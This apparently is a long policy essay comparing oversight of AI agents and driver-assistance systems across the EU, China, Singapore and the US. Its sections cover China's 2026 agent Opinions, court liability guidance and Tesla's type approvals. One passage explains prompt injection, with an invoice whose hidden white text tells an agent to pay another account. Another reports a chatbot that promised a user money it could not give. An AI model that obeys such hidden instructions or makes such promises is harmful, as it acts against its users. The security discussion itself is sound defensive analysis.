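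*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) offers one reply to Green in defence of oversight. It argues that correcting errors is only one of several reasons to involve a person, who may also take responsibility, treat the affected person with dignity, or slow a process down. A borrower who missed two payments during an illness has a reason to want to explain this to someone, even if the model predicts defaults better than any loan officer. Experiments on accuracy do not bear on this argument. But it supports a right to be heard after a refusal, as in the GDPR, more than it supports having an employee monitor the system.

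The other answer is that oversight fails under bad conditions, which law can improve. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) names four things an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. Articles 14 and 26 cover power and knowledge fairly well through their requirements on override, interpretation and authority. They do much less about fatigue or a manager who rewards speed. On automation bias, Article 14 requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it, which is weak protection.

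Green proposed moving the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that its use is justified and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. Article 14 partly does this by making the provider responsible for design, but it does not expressly require a test of how many known errors overseers catch. The unfinished technical standards could add such a test, in which case the sixteen-month delay would have benefited the people these systems judge. Without one, a bank could comply in December 2027 with a well-designed screen, a trained employee and a reversal rate close to zero, and nobody would know whether the software was rarely wrong or the employee had stopped checking its decisions.

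## China's 2026 policy on AI agents

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued the country's first national policy specifically on AI agents. They were the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planner), and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Their Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents ("the Opinions") promote agents in fields from farming to the courts. The Opinions also propose a way to divide decisions between an agent and its user, with stricter controls in sensitive sectors.

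Until then, Chinese policy had mostly dealt with agents indirectly. The *Lexicon* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, found in October 2025 that only standards and think-tank reports referred to agents explicitly, and these were generally not binding. The rules for generative AI already covered agents that generated text, and the rules for recommendation algorithms covered agents that recommended products.

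### Three classes of decision

The Opinions define agents as intelligent systems that can autonomously perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute. In both the Chinese text and the English translation printed by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, "and" joins the five abilities, so a system presumably needs all of them. The definition would therefore cover software that reads each bill, remembers earlier deliveries, works out what the company owes and pays it, but not a script that pays every bill on the thirtieth of the month. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, and it seems to cover agents that ask permission at every step as well as those that never ask.

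In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), item 6 of 38 distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know what an agent does on its own and have the final say over it. The agent must also stay within the authorisation it has received.

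The item calls for clear boundaries between the classes but doesn't define them or give examples. Geopolitechs lists some practical questions this leaves for product designers, such as whether an agent may place orders, delete files, email customers or approve loans.

Suppose a company in Shenzhen gives an agent its supplier bills. A bill for 38,000 yuan arrives for forty chairs, but the warehouse received only thirty-six. The agent drafts an email to the supplier about the missing four, sends it, and pays 34,200 yuan for the rest. One reasonable way to apply the three classes would be this:

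| Step | Likely class | What the user's final say could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the email | Left to the agent | The user can edit the draft or throw it away |
| Send the email | Needs authorisation, perhaps once for all routine messages | The user can stop the email before it leaves, but not afterwards |
| Pay 34,200 yuan | Needs authorisation, perhaps up to a fixed limit | The user can block the payment, or try to recover it from the supplier |
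| Change the supplier's bank account | Reserved for the user | Only a person can make the change |

The last row is there because fraudsters often send false notices of new bank details, and an agent that acts on one will pay the fraudster every month.

The middle rows depend on what "authorisation" means, and Item 6 allows two readings. If the company can authorise all payments under 50,000 yuan when it installs the agent, the agent will pay this bill without asking anyone. If each payment needs its own authorisation, a clerk has to release it. A maker that wants to sell an agent that rarely interrupts will prefer the first reading.

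The phrase "final say" is also ambiguous, because the item applies it to actions that the agent takes on its own. If the user decided such an action beforehand, it would become one that needs authorisation. So the phrase must mean something like the ability to watch, stop and undo, which is close to what Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A user can undo changes to a draft but usually can't undo a sent email, so a cautious designer would put irreversible steps in one of the other two classes, whatever their cost.

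The user may also not be the person whom the decision affects. Item 6 gives no rights to the supplier who receives 34,200 yuan instead of 38,000, or to a borrower whom a bank's agent turns down, although the borrower can still use China's privacy law to refuse a purely automated decision. Article 14 has the same gap. Inside a company, it is unclear whether "user" means the clerk at the screen or the employer, who may have told the clerk not to interfere.

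### Strict rules for sensitive sectors, self-assessment for offices

Item 11 also divides agents by where companies use them. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the sector's regulator decide in which situations companies may use agents. These regulators are then to apply measures such as filing (registering a product with the authorities), testing and recall. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' own compliance assessments, on reporting, and on rules that platforms and industry bodies write themselves.

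The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, but Item 3 supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which suggests that these may be among them. Geopolitechs expects the strict treatment to extend to finance, government approvals and the courts too. It concludes that companies selling in these sectors will have to compete on testing records and safety design as well as model quality.

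The agent in Shenzhen could fall into either category. Handling bills is office work, but the agent also moves money through a bank. If payments count as finance, its maker may have to file the product and submit it for testing. If they don't, the maker assesses itself.

The two divisions also give control to different parties, item 6 to the user and item 11 to the state, which can keep agents out of a field or order a recall even when users are satisfied. Bradford's state-driven model suggested that Chinese oversight would serve the state's ability to intervene at least as much as the user's. The treatment of sensitive sectors fits that model, as does item 5, which requires an agent's behaviour to conform to "mainstream societal values". Article 14 has no such requirement. The treatment of office agents fits the model less well, because the companies largely supervise themselves.

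Much of the oversight in the Opinions does not depend on an attentive employee. Item 2 calls for tools that detect an agent's improper behaviour, block it and repair the effects. Item 7 suggests records that others can verify, possibly with blockchain, so investigators can trace what an agent did in important settings. Item 10 calls for people and machines to review risky actions together and intercept them. This is a sensible direction because people are poor at catching a machine's errors, but most of these are tools the agencies want developed.

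### Legal force and the date of 15 July

The Opinions are a policy document and bind companies very little by themselves. They set no start date or fines. Most items direct officials to study, explore, encourage or accelerate something. Item 5 calls for faster research into the policies and regulations that agents need, which implies that those rules did not yet exist. Even filing, testing and recall are to happen "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so a regulator would need a power granted elsewhere to order a recall.

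The agencies' own description also supports this reading. When reporters asked what would come next, an official of the internet regulator promised supporting policies, coordination and monitoring, and did not mention penalties. The state news agency Xinhua calls the document "guidelines" in its English summary, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Chinese ministries also use the title "implementation opinions" for plain industrial policy, as in MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which promotes agents in factories.

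The Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which five agencies published on 10 April, take effect on 15 July 2026. Some trade articles wrongly describe the agent policy as binding from that date. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the authorities were responding to the rapid growth of companion apps and to risks such as emotional dependency. The measures apply to services that imitate a human personality for sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service bots and workplace assistants, so they do not affect the agent that pays for chairs.

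The mix-up probably comes from the word "agent", which Chinese apps also use for characters that people create and chat with. According to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), ByteDance's app Doubao told users that its agent feature would end on 15 July. Alibaba's Qwen announced that it would disable human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its wider agent functions on 15 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested about their lost chat histories.

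Companies responded to the Opinions by signing pledges, which item 13 encourages. In July the China Internet Association released a pact on personal information in AI agents, and TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) names Baidu among the companies involved. In November, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi joined a wider "self-discipline convention" of twenty organisations, led by a research institute under the industry ministry. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments, which include trust mechanisms, user protection and making different companies' agents work together. This last commitment is commercially sensitive because several signatories own apps that other firms want their agents to use.

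Within a few months, the same companies in China withdrew products before a binding rule took effect and signed promises after a non-binding one. The legal force of the two documents can explain this difference, but shared values about control cannot. The comparison is imperfect because chat characters may have earned these companies little and so been easier to give up than agents that shop and pay.

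Firmer rules for agents may follow. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, called in its 2026 plan for faster progress on AI legislation. Rules could also come through hardware. In November, China News Service's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reported that the industry ministry would tighten its management of network access for agent devices. A phone maker in China needs a network-access licence before it can sell a model, so a licence condition would bind it in a way that the Opinions do not.

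### Subsidies, targets and OpenClaw

Only ten of the 38 items, 5 to 14, make up the part on security and governance. Nineteen describe uses that the government wants to see, and the other nine concern research, standards and the industry's growth. These counts don't measure each part's importance, but the content shows that the policy is meant to promote the use of agents. Item 22 promotes agents for online shopping and bill payment, which are the kind of actions that item 6 might reserve for the user. Other items recommend agents for grading homework, dispatching electricity and assisting with court cases from start to finish.

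The policy also serves a numerical target. The State Council's "AI+" plan, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), aims for an adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, AI agents, and similar applications" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) cites the 70% figure and calls the Opinions a concrete measure for carrying out the plan. Because the target counts devices and agents together, widespread use of new phones could meet much of it even if people delegated very little to agents. The target also does not specify how much agents should do without asking.

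Local and state bodies have joined the campaign. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the goal of 90% by 2030 for that city. A tender from the Shanghai Municipal Government offers up to 65.98 million yuan, roughly $9 million, for shared agents and knowledge bases for its officials. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, interprets a State Council document of April 2026 as encouraging state-owned companies to adopt agents.

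The state also protects the industry. About two weeks before the Opinions appeared, a foreign investment review body blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, which sells a general-purpose agent developed by a startup in Wuhan, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. China Policy takes the decision as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive.

OpenClaw shows how promoting AI agents can conflict with controlling them. It is an open-source agent that runs on people's own computers and can use their files, accounts and messages. In March 2026 it became a craze in China, and crowds lined up outside Tencent's Shenzhen office for help installing it. Local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi moved to subsidise projects built on it.

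The access that makes such an agent useful also makes it dangerous. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026) describes security research on open-source agents that found stolen credentials, leaks of company data and prompt injection. In prompt injection, hidden instructions in a web page or email trick the agent into acting against its user. For example, a supplier's invoice could contain an instruction to pay a different account, hidden in white text on a white background. Item 6 forbids an agent to exceed its authorisation, but a tricked agent may treat the hidden instruction as authorised.

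Chinese authorities issued warnings about OpenClaw, and in March the press reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, had received notices not to install it on office computers. The restrictions did not ban private use. So within one month, some officials were paying for OpenClaw projects while others kept it off their own computers. Their different jobs explain much of this, since city governments compete to attract new industries and security officials answer for leaks of state data.

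Standards bodies then issued more systematic guidance. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report from a major standards body that identifies eleven threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. In July the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published a guide for organisations that use agents, with advice for each stage from first assessment to switching the agent off. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) reports that the guide "requires" a security assessment before use. But Hong Kong's privacy regulator, PCPD (2026), gives the document's title as a "practice guide", a type of text that recommends measures rather than imposing them.

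The Hong Kong regulator drew on that guide for its own checklist, which includes some basic precautions. It advises users to define why the agent needs personal data, choose an agent with built-in safeguards, download it from an official source and check that nobody has altered the installation file. TC260 then consulted for two weeks, until 12 August, on security requirements for how agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

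This sequence supports the explanation based on the stage of adoption. China had almost no policy on agents in October 2025, and by early November 2026 it had a national document, a security guide and two industry pacts. In between, millions of people heard of OpenClaw and many installed it. The number of agents with access to people's accounts grew over those months, while Chinese attitudes to authority can hardly have changed.

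### What the Supreme People's Court wrote about autonomy

If an agent loses its user's money, liability rules decide who bears the loss. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion with 24 provisions on AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion guides judges in applying existing statutes such as the Civil Code. It is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation, but it carries considerable authority in practice.

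By default, a person harmed by an AI system must prove that someone else was at fault. Chinese law presumes fault unless the defendant disproves it, or imposes liability without fault, only where a statute provides for it. The court chose the mildest of these rules because it feared that heavier liability would discourage innovation while the industry is young. Brazilian officials used the same economic reasoning to argue against human review, and British ministers used it to argue for looser rules on automated decisions.

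When judging fault, courts should consider how autonomous and transparent the AI system is, what risks it carries, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how well each could foresee and control the risk. The AI system bears no responsibility. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, according to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. The less a user decides, the more the outcome depends on the product's design. The standard is stricter still for robots and other AI with a physical body.

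If the Shenzhen agent pays a forged bill of 60,000 yuan, the company can recover the money from the maker only by proving fault. For example, it could show that the agent never checked new bank details even though this kind of fraud is common. If the maker designed the agent to pay without asking anyone, the commentary supports the company's claim. If the agent had an approval screen and the company switched it off, the maker has a good defence. So even without a law on agents requiring it, the maker has a reason to offer some human control and the company has a reason to leave it on.

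But proof may be hard to get because the maker holds the records of how the agent works. The court recognised this problem in copyright cases, where a developer may have to produce evidence about its training data and how its model operates. A company that cannot see why its agent accepted a forged bill would benefit from a similar requirement.

A January 2026 ruling by the Hangzhou Internet Court shows how the fault rule works for chatbots. A chatbot gave a user wrong information, promised him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong, and told him to sue. He sued and lost. According to the law firm Gowling WLG (2026), the court held that an AI system is not a legal subject and cannot act as anyone's representative, and that the chatbot's promise did not express its provider's intent. The ruling does not settle what happens when a company has an agent write to its suppliers and the agent offers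 one of them a higher price. In that case the supplier would sue the company that used the agent, and that company had at least chosen to let the agent negotiate.

For vehicle accidents in which a defect and the driver's fault both contribute, the opinion refers courts to Article 1172 of the Civil Code, which divides liability according to each party's share (Internet Info Agency, *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI*, 2026).

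### Singapore, the United States and Backer's comparison

Singapore published guidance on agents before China did. Its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, issued a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it, and to choose the checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. For an agent buying chairs, a company might require approval before any payment but not before an email.

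A note on the University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) calls the Chinese approach "top-down" and Singapore's "bottom-up". That description fits hospitals and power grids, where Chinese regulators are to decide which uses they allow. It fits offices less well, because a software maker that assesses its own invoice agent under item 11 is in much the same position as one that follows Singapore's framework. Neither faces a fine under these documents for choosing its checkpoints badly.

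The United States has done less at the federal level. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to Congress, found no federal guidance specifically on AI agents. An advisory on the careful adoption of agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, could count as such guidance, but it is about cybersecurity. Zhao observes that the United States has no national liability standard comparable to the Chinese court's, and that judges apply each state's law case by case.

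When an American company buys an invoice agent, the limits on the agent come mainly from the company's bank, its insurer, its contract with the maker and its state's courts. This fits the description of the American approach as market-driven. American agents do not necessarily act more freely than Chinese ones, because a bank can be stricter than a regulator, and the Chinese document does not stop a company from giving its agent a large standing authorisation.

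The broadest comparison of such documents is a working paper by Larry Catá Backer, a law professor at Pennsylvania State University. Its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026). The paper compares thirteen instruments from governments and international bodies, and focuses on the Chinese Opinions. The others include the EU AI Act, Singapore's framework, a guide for Canadian civil servants, and an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026.

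Backer finds that the documents use the same terms, such as autonomy, oversight, accountability and transparency, for different purposes. In his reading, the EU wants to protect fundamental rights, Singapore wants to protect the integrity of its market, and Canada wants to keep its bureaucracy accountable. The Five Eyes advisory is meant to support cybersecurity, and the African Union's strategy is meant to support development. He describes China as pursuing "socialist modernization under party-state coordination" and the United States as combining market sovereignty with national security.

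The Chinese Opinions pursue several aims at once, including industrial growth, users' control over agents, state security and the protection of old people from emotional dependence on machines. Assigning each government a single purpose is therefore convenient but has the same weakness that Huq found in Bradford's labels. The shared vocabulary is also less surprising because several of the documents cover AI in general, including the Biden executive order of 2023, which predates most commercial agents.

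Backer argues that the documents' common words conceal sharp differences in operation. He also suggests that governments emphasise their differences in their rhetoric, and that the operative text may vary less. He attributes part of the similarity to officials who study and imitate one another's documents. The two claims appear to conflict, but both could be true if the wording is similar and the institutions that apply it differ.

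The oversight provisions support that reading. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, item 6 of China's policy and Singapore's checkpoints all let an agent take some actions without prior approval, provided that a person can supervise it and intervene. A maker of invoice software could probably satisfy the wording of all three with one set of controls. Ignoring the provisions could bring a large fine in Europe if the software counted as high-risk, once the postponed duties apply. Singapore's framework would impose no penalty. In China, the consequences would depend on whether a regulator had classed the use as sensitive.

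Backer is also concerned that none of the documents deals adequately with agents that govern. The Chinese Opinions, for example, encourage agents that assist with administrative approvals, review evidence for judges and guide public opinion online. In those cases the "user" with the final say is an official, and item 6 has no provisions for the citizens affected.

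## Tesla's driver-assistance system under three regulators

The policies on AI agents are too new to show how one product changes from country to country, but cars allow that comparison. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system in the United States, the European Union and China. It steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and motorways. The driver must watch the road and remains responsible for what the car does, so the system is Level 2 on the scale engineers use. Cars that drive themselves, such as Waymo's taxis, belong to Levels 3 and 4. TechNode reports that China has a separate mandatory standard for those levels from July 2027.

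Tesla calls the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in America, and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe and China. Because one company makes all the versions, their differences probably come from the rules, the local markets, the cars' hardware and the drivers.

### Checks before sale and checks afterwards

American law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla may sell a model once it declares that the model meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can later investigate suspected defects and force a recall. No federal safety standard deals specifically with Level 2 systems, so Tesla can send a new version to its customers' cars as soon as the company is satisfied with it.

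In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle or component before anyone may sell it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 of these type approvals a year, and the components it assesses include driver-assistance systems. Approval also covers software. The maker gives the relevant software an identification number and needs the authority's agreement to make a change that affects the approved characteristics.

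China requires permission in advance too. The industry ministry keeps a catalogue of cars that companies may produce, and it excludes any model that fails a mandatory standard, according to the official drafting note on China's new standard for Level 2 systems. In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator tightened control of software updates, which carmakers must file with the authorities before sending them out.

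Suppose Tesla's engineers improve how the car turns left across oncoming traffic. American owners could have the new version overnight. Dutch owners would have to wait for RDW to decide whether the approval covered it, and Chinese owners would have to wait for the authorities to deal with the filing. If the new version made dangerous turns, American drivers would discover this first.

### Eyes, hands and UN Regulation 171

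Europe's technical rules for Level 2 systems come largely from *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts international vehicle rules. Neither the United States nor China has joined the agreement that makes this regulation binding.

According to the introduction to the regulation, the basic difficulty with human supervision is that the better the system works, the more the driver trusts it and the less she supervises it. The car therefore has to monitor the driver, using a camera that tracks her gaze and sensors that detect her hands on the wheel.

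If the driver looks down at her phone, the car must warn her within five seconds to look up. Three seconds later it must repeat the warning more forcefully, with a sound or a vibration. After another five seconds it must signal her to take control. If she still doesn't respond, it must begin a safe stop within ten seconds of the first forceful warning, at most 18 seconds after she looked away. At 100 km/h the car can travel about 140 metres before it must give the first warning and 500 metres before it must begin stopping. Manufacturers can set shorter time limits.

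The original text requires a warning within five seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel, or within ten if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. The later 01 series of amendments allows hands-free driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h.

This is much more specific than Article 14 of the AI Act, but it still measures posture rather than attention. According to the regulation itself, current systems cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

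Two other provisions became important in Tesla's case. The system may not let the driver set a default margin above the speed limit, and makers may not mislead customers about the level of automation.

### The Dutch approval

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system in April 2026 after examining it for more than a year and a half. RDW used an exemption in EU law for technology that existing rules don't foresee, which requires the maker to show that the technology is at least as safe as what the rules already allow. The approval is provisional and covers only the Netherlands until the other member states vote, although they may recognise it individually in the meantime.

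Drivers don't have to hold the wheel. Sensors check that their eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take over. A driver who doesn't pay attention gets a series of warnings, and if she keeps ignoring them, she temporarily loses access to the system.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate in June 2026, reports more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours. RDW carried them out on test tracks and public roads, in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. By the time of the explanation, nearly 40,000 equipped cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

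That is a substantial investigation, but the last figure is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Netherlands has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving would result in about 0.1 deaths. A system several times more dangerous than the average driver could still go those two months without a fatal crash. RDW also doesn't define a "relevant" incident or say what share of the distance was driven with the system switched on.

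The safety comparison also has a weakness. RDW compared recent Teslas without the system to test vehicles that had it. People driving a test vehicle are probably more alert than owners who have used the system on the same commute for six months. RDW may have allowed for this, but it has not published the analysis, citing commercially sensitive information.

When RDW announced the approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict monitoring. The wording in the June explanation is "at least as safe as", which is easier to defend and closer to the legal test.

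RDW also warns that the American and European versions are not comparable, because the software and its functions differ. Neither Tesla nor its critics can therefore use American crash statistics or defects as proof of how safe the European version is. AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Tesla tried to persuade European regulators with an exaggerated claim that the system is ten times safer than human drivers.

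### National recognitions and the speed offset

ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) records that Lithuania was the first member state to recognise the Dutch approval, in May, followed by Estonia. Denmark and Belgium had also recognised it by June. By late November nearly a dozen countries had, the most populous being Italy.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, has led the opposition. In a June letter, ETSC (2026) asked transport ministers to wait for independently checked evidence from Dutch roads. It argued that independent research had found no safety benefit from such systems beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. It also asked who would investigate a crash, since Europe has no independent body like the American National Transportation Safety Board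 (NTSB).

A Swiss representative raised the same question at a meeting of national officials on 1 July, asking whether RDW would monitor the system in countries that adopt its approval. ETSC reports that RDW said it would contact the authorities in a country where a problem arose to discuss it. This answer leaves open who would look for problems in those countries.

ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) mainly argues that more capable assistance makes drivers worse supervisors. The drafters of Regulation 171 held the same view, so the disagreement is about whether monitoring solves the problem. RDW considers the monitoring strict enough. ETSC replies that nobody has shown it works over months of ordinary use, and judging by the published evidence, ETSC is correct.

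The objection with the clearest legal basis concerned speed. American owners can choose among driving modes such as Sloth, Chill, Hurry and Mad Max, some of which exceed the speed limit. According to World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*, Tesla replaced these modes in Europe with a function that adapts to the speed of traffic and a "Speed Offset" that lets the driver set a margin above the limit. At first the margin could be as high as 50%, which allowed 75 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit.

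ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on governments to reject both functions. The wording of Regulation 171 supports ETSC's case against the offset. An exemption can depart from the regulation, but a function for exceeding the speed limit seems unlikely to be as safe as one that keeps to it.

Swedish officials agreed. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reports that the country's Transport Administration recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed the offset. An investigator at Sweden's other transport authority wrote that he was "quite surprised" to learn that the system could speed at all. Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology* also quotes a Finnish official who wondered about hands-free driving on icy roads.

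Estonian and Danish officials accepted the same function because the driver remains responsible for the car's speed. Denmark and Sweden resemble each other in most surveys of values, so a Nordic attitude to machines does not explain why Denmark recognised the system and Sweden resisted it.

### The vote on 15 December

The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, made up of the member states, decides whether the approval will apply throughout the EU. It met twice without voting. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December.

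Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the EU's 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of its population.

The support visible so far falls short of that. Ministers in Germany (84 million people) and France (69 million) have backed approval. The Netherlands (18 million), Italy (59 million), Belgium (12 million), Denmark (6 million), Lithuania (3 million) and Estonia (1 million) already allow the system. If all eight vote yes, they will represent 252 million people, or 56% of the EU's population. Tesla would then need seven more countries with at least 41 million people between them. Spain, with 49 million, could meet the population requirement alone, but Tesla would still need six more countries. Several of the smaller states that have recognised the approval could be among them.

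Even this count may be slightly too high, because a country that allows the system at home may still vote against it in Brussels. In June, Estonia had not decided how to vote.

France's position mattered a great deal because, had it stayed opposed, governments representing 293 million of the remaining 381 million people would have had to vote yes. France had initially said it would reject the system as it stood, and in September it announced its own tests. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* that in October Germany's transport minister supported fast approval and Tesla offered to change the system's name.

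Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) lists the concessions Tesla made under pressure from France, Germany and others. Tesla tightened driver monitoring, gave up the name Full Self-Driving and cut the maximum offset above the speed limit from 50% to 10%, so the car can now go up to 55 where the limit is 50. On 4 December the French transport minister announced that France would vote in favour of EU authorization.

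The concession reduces the offset but doesn't remove it, so it doesn't answer ETSC's legal argument. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the Commission wanted further safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval and all the national recognitions lapse. But a rejection also requires a qualified majority, so if support falls short of 65% without one, the Commission could amend its proposal and try again.

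### The Xiaomi crash and China's mandatory standard

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric car, crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, killing the driver and two passengers. The driver was using the car's assistance system or had just taken over from it. Ge (2025), in *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*, attributes the crash to driver misuse and writes that the crash raised public doubts about exaggerated advertising.

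Judging from Xiaomi's own log, misuse appears to be only part of the cause. The system was driving at 116 km/h towards roadworks that closed the lane, and it warned of the obstacle only a few seconds before the car hit a concrete barrier. A more attentive driver might have seen the roadworks sooner, but the software was also late to detect them.

China's authorities dealt with the advertising first. In April 2025 the industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" for systems that need a supervising driver, and to stop testing unfinished software on customers. Tesla had launched a limited version of its city-driving software in China in February 2025 and soon suspended it while waiting for approval. Tesla later renamed the software Tesla Assisted Driving at the regulators' request, well before it changed the name in Europe.

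A binding technical standard, GB 47955-2026 on the safety of Level 2 systems, took longer. The authorities approved it on 27 June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The drafters had begun work in January 2024, before the crash, and spent the following months going through Regulation 171 clause by clause, though the crash may well have added urgency.

The result is a legal transplant with changes. The September 2025 draft took over the UN's warning times almost unchanged but treated hands, lockouts and training more strictly:

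| | UN Regulation 171, original text | UN Regulation 171, 01 series | Chinese draft, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | Warning within 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver watches the road | Hands-free driving allowed on motorways up to 130 km/h | Same times as the original UN text, with no motorway exception |
| Eyes off the road | Warning within 5 seconds, a stronger one 3 seconds later | Same | Same |
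| Lockout | For the rest of the drive, after repeated failures to respond | 30 minutes | At least 30 minutes, for simpler systems too |
| Proof of training | None | None | At every start, by face or other biometric check, or by account login |

Under the draft, a driver would lose the system for 30 minutes if the car had to stop itself once because she did not respond, or if she received three forceful warnings within any 30 minutes. Every 30 days, she would also have to confirm that she had read the instructions, using two separate actions so that one careless tap would not be enough.

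The draft also included a test directly relevant to the Anhui crash. A car travelling at the highest speed its driver can set must handle a construction site, by day and by night, without hitting anything. Like the UN text, the draft forbade a default margin above the speed limit, so Tesla's European offset would not comply in China.

*China mandates safety rules for driver-assist systems as adoption hits 70%* (Li, 2026) describes the final standard as stricter than international rules. The ministry's announcement of the final text also claims that its requirements for monitoring and informing drivers are more detailed than the UN's. But the Chinese rules are fairly permissive about manoeuvres. The draft set out conditions under which a car may change lanes on its own initiative, cross junctions and go round roundabouts, whereas the original UN Regulation 171 left the requirements for system-initiated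 manoeuvres blank. ETSC complains that Tesla's functions go beyond even the next planned version of the UN rules, but in China any carmaker can offer similar functions if it passes the tests.

Companies had a large part in writing the standard. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) lists Xiaomi, BYD, a Huawei affiliate, BMW, Volkswagen and Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary among the drafters, so Tesla helped draft rules it will have to follow. An earlier round of consultation drew 1,764 comments from 64 organisations. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* gives new models 13 months from the starting date to comply in full and already approved models 25 months, until early 2029.

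### The Chinese rollout of 4 December

Tesla began sending its city-driving software to some Chinese cars on 4 December 2026. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) lists what the system can do under supervision, including changing lanes and handling junctions, roundabouts and motorway ramps. The driver must take over at toll stations. Only cars with Tesla's newer AI4 computer can run the software, and buyers wait two to six weeks for activation.

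The regulatory breakthrough that the Reuters report describes is partial. A day earlier, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had told shareholders that the company would probably obtain approval for Full Self-Driving in China that month, which implies that Tesla did not yet have approval. TechNode likewise cautions that the rollout does not establish broader approval. Musk has set targets for China since 2024 and repeatedly missed them.

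### American investigations, recalls and a dispute over the name

In the United States, regulators have mostly intervened after Tesla released its software. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the system could roll through stop signs or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. That December, it recalled about two million cars because its simpler Autopilot system did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla addressed both problems with software updates, so owners did not have to visit a garage. In spring 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the second update had worked.

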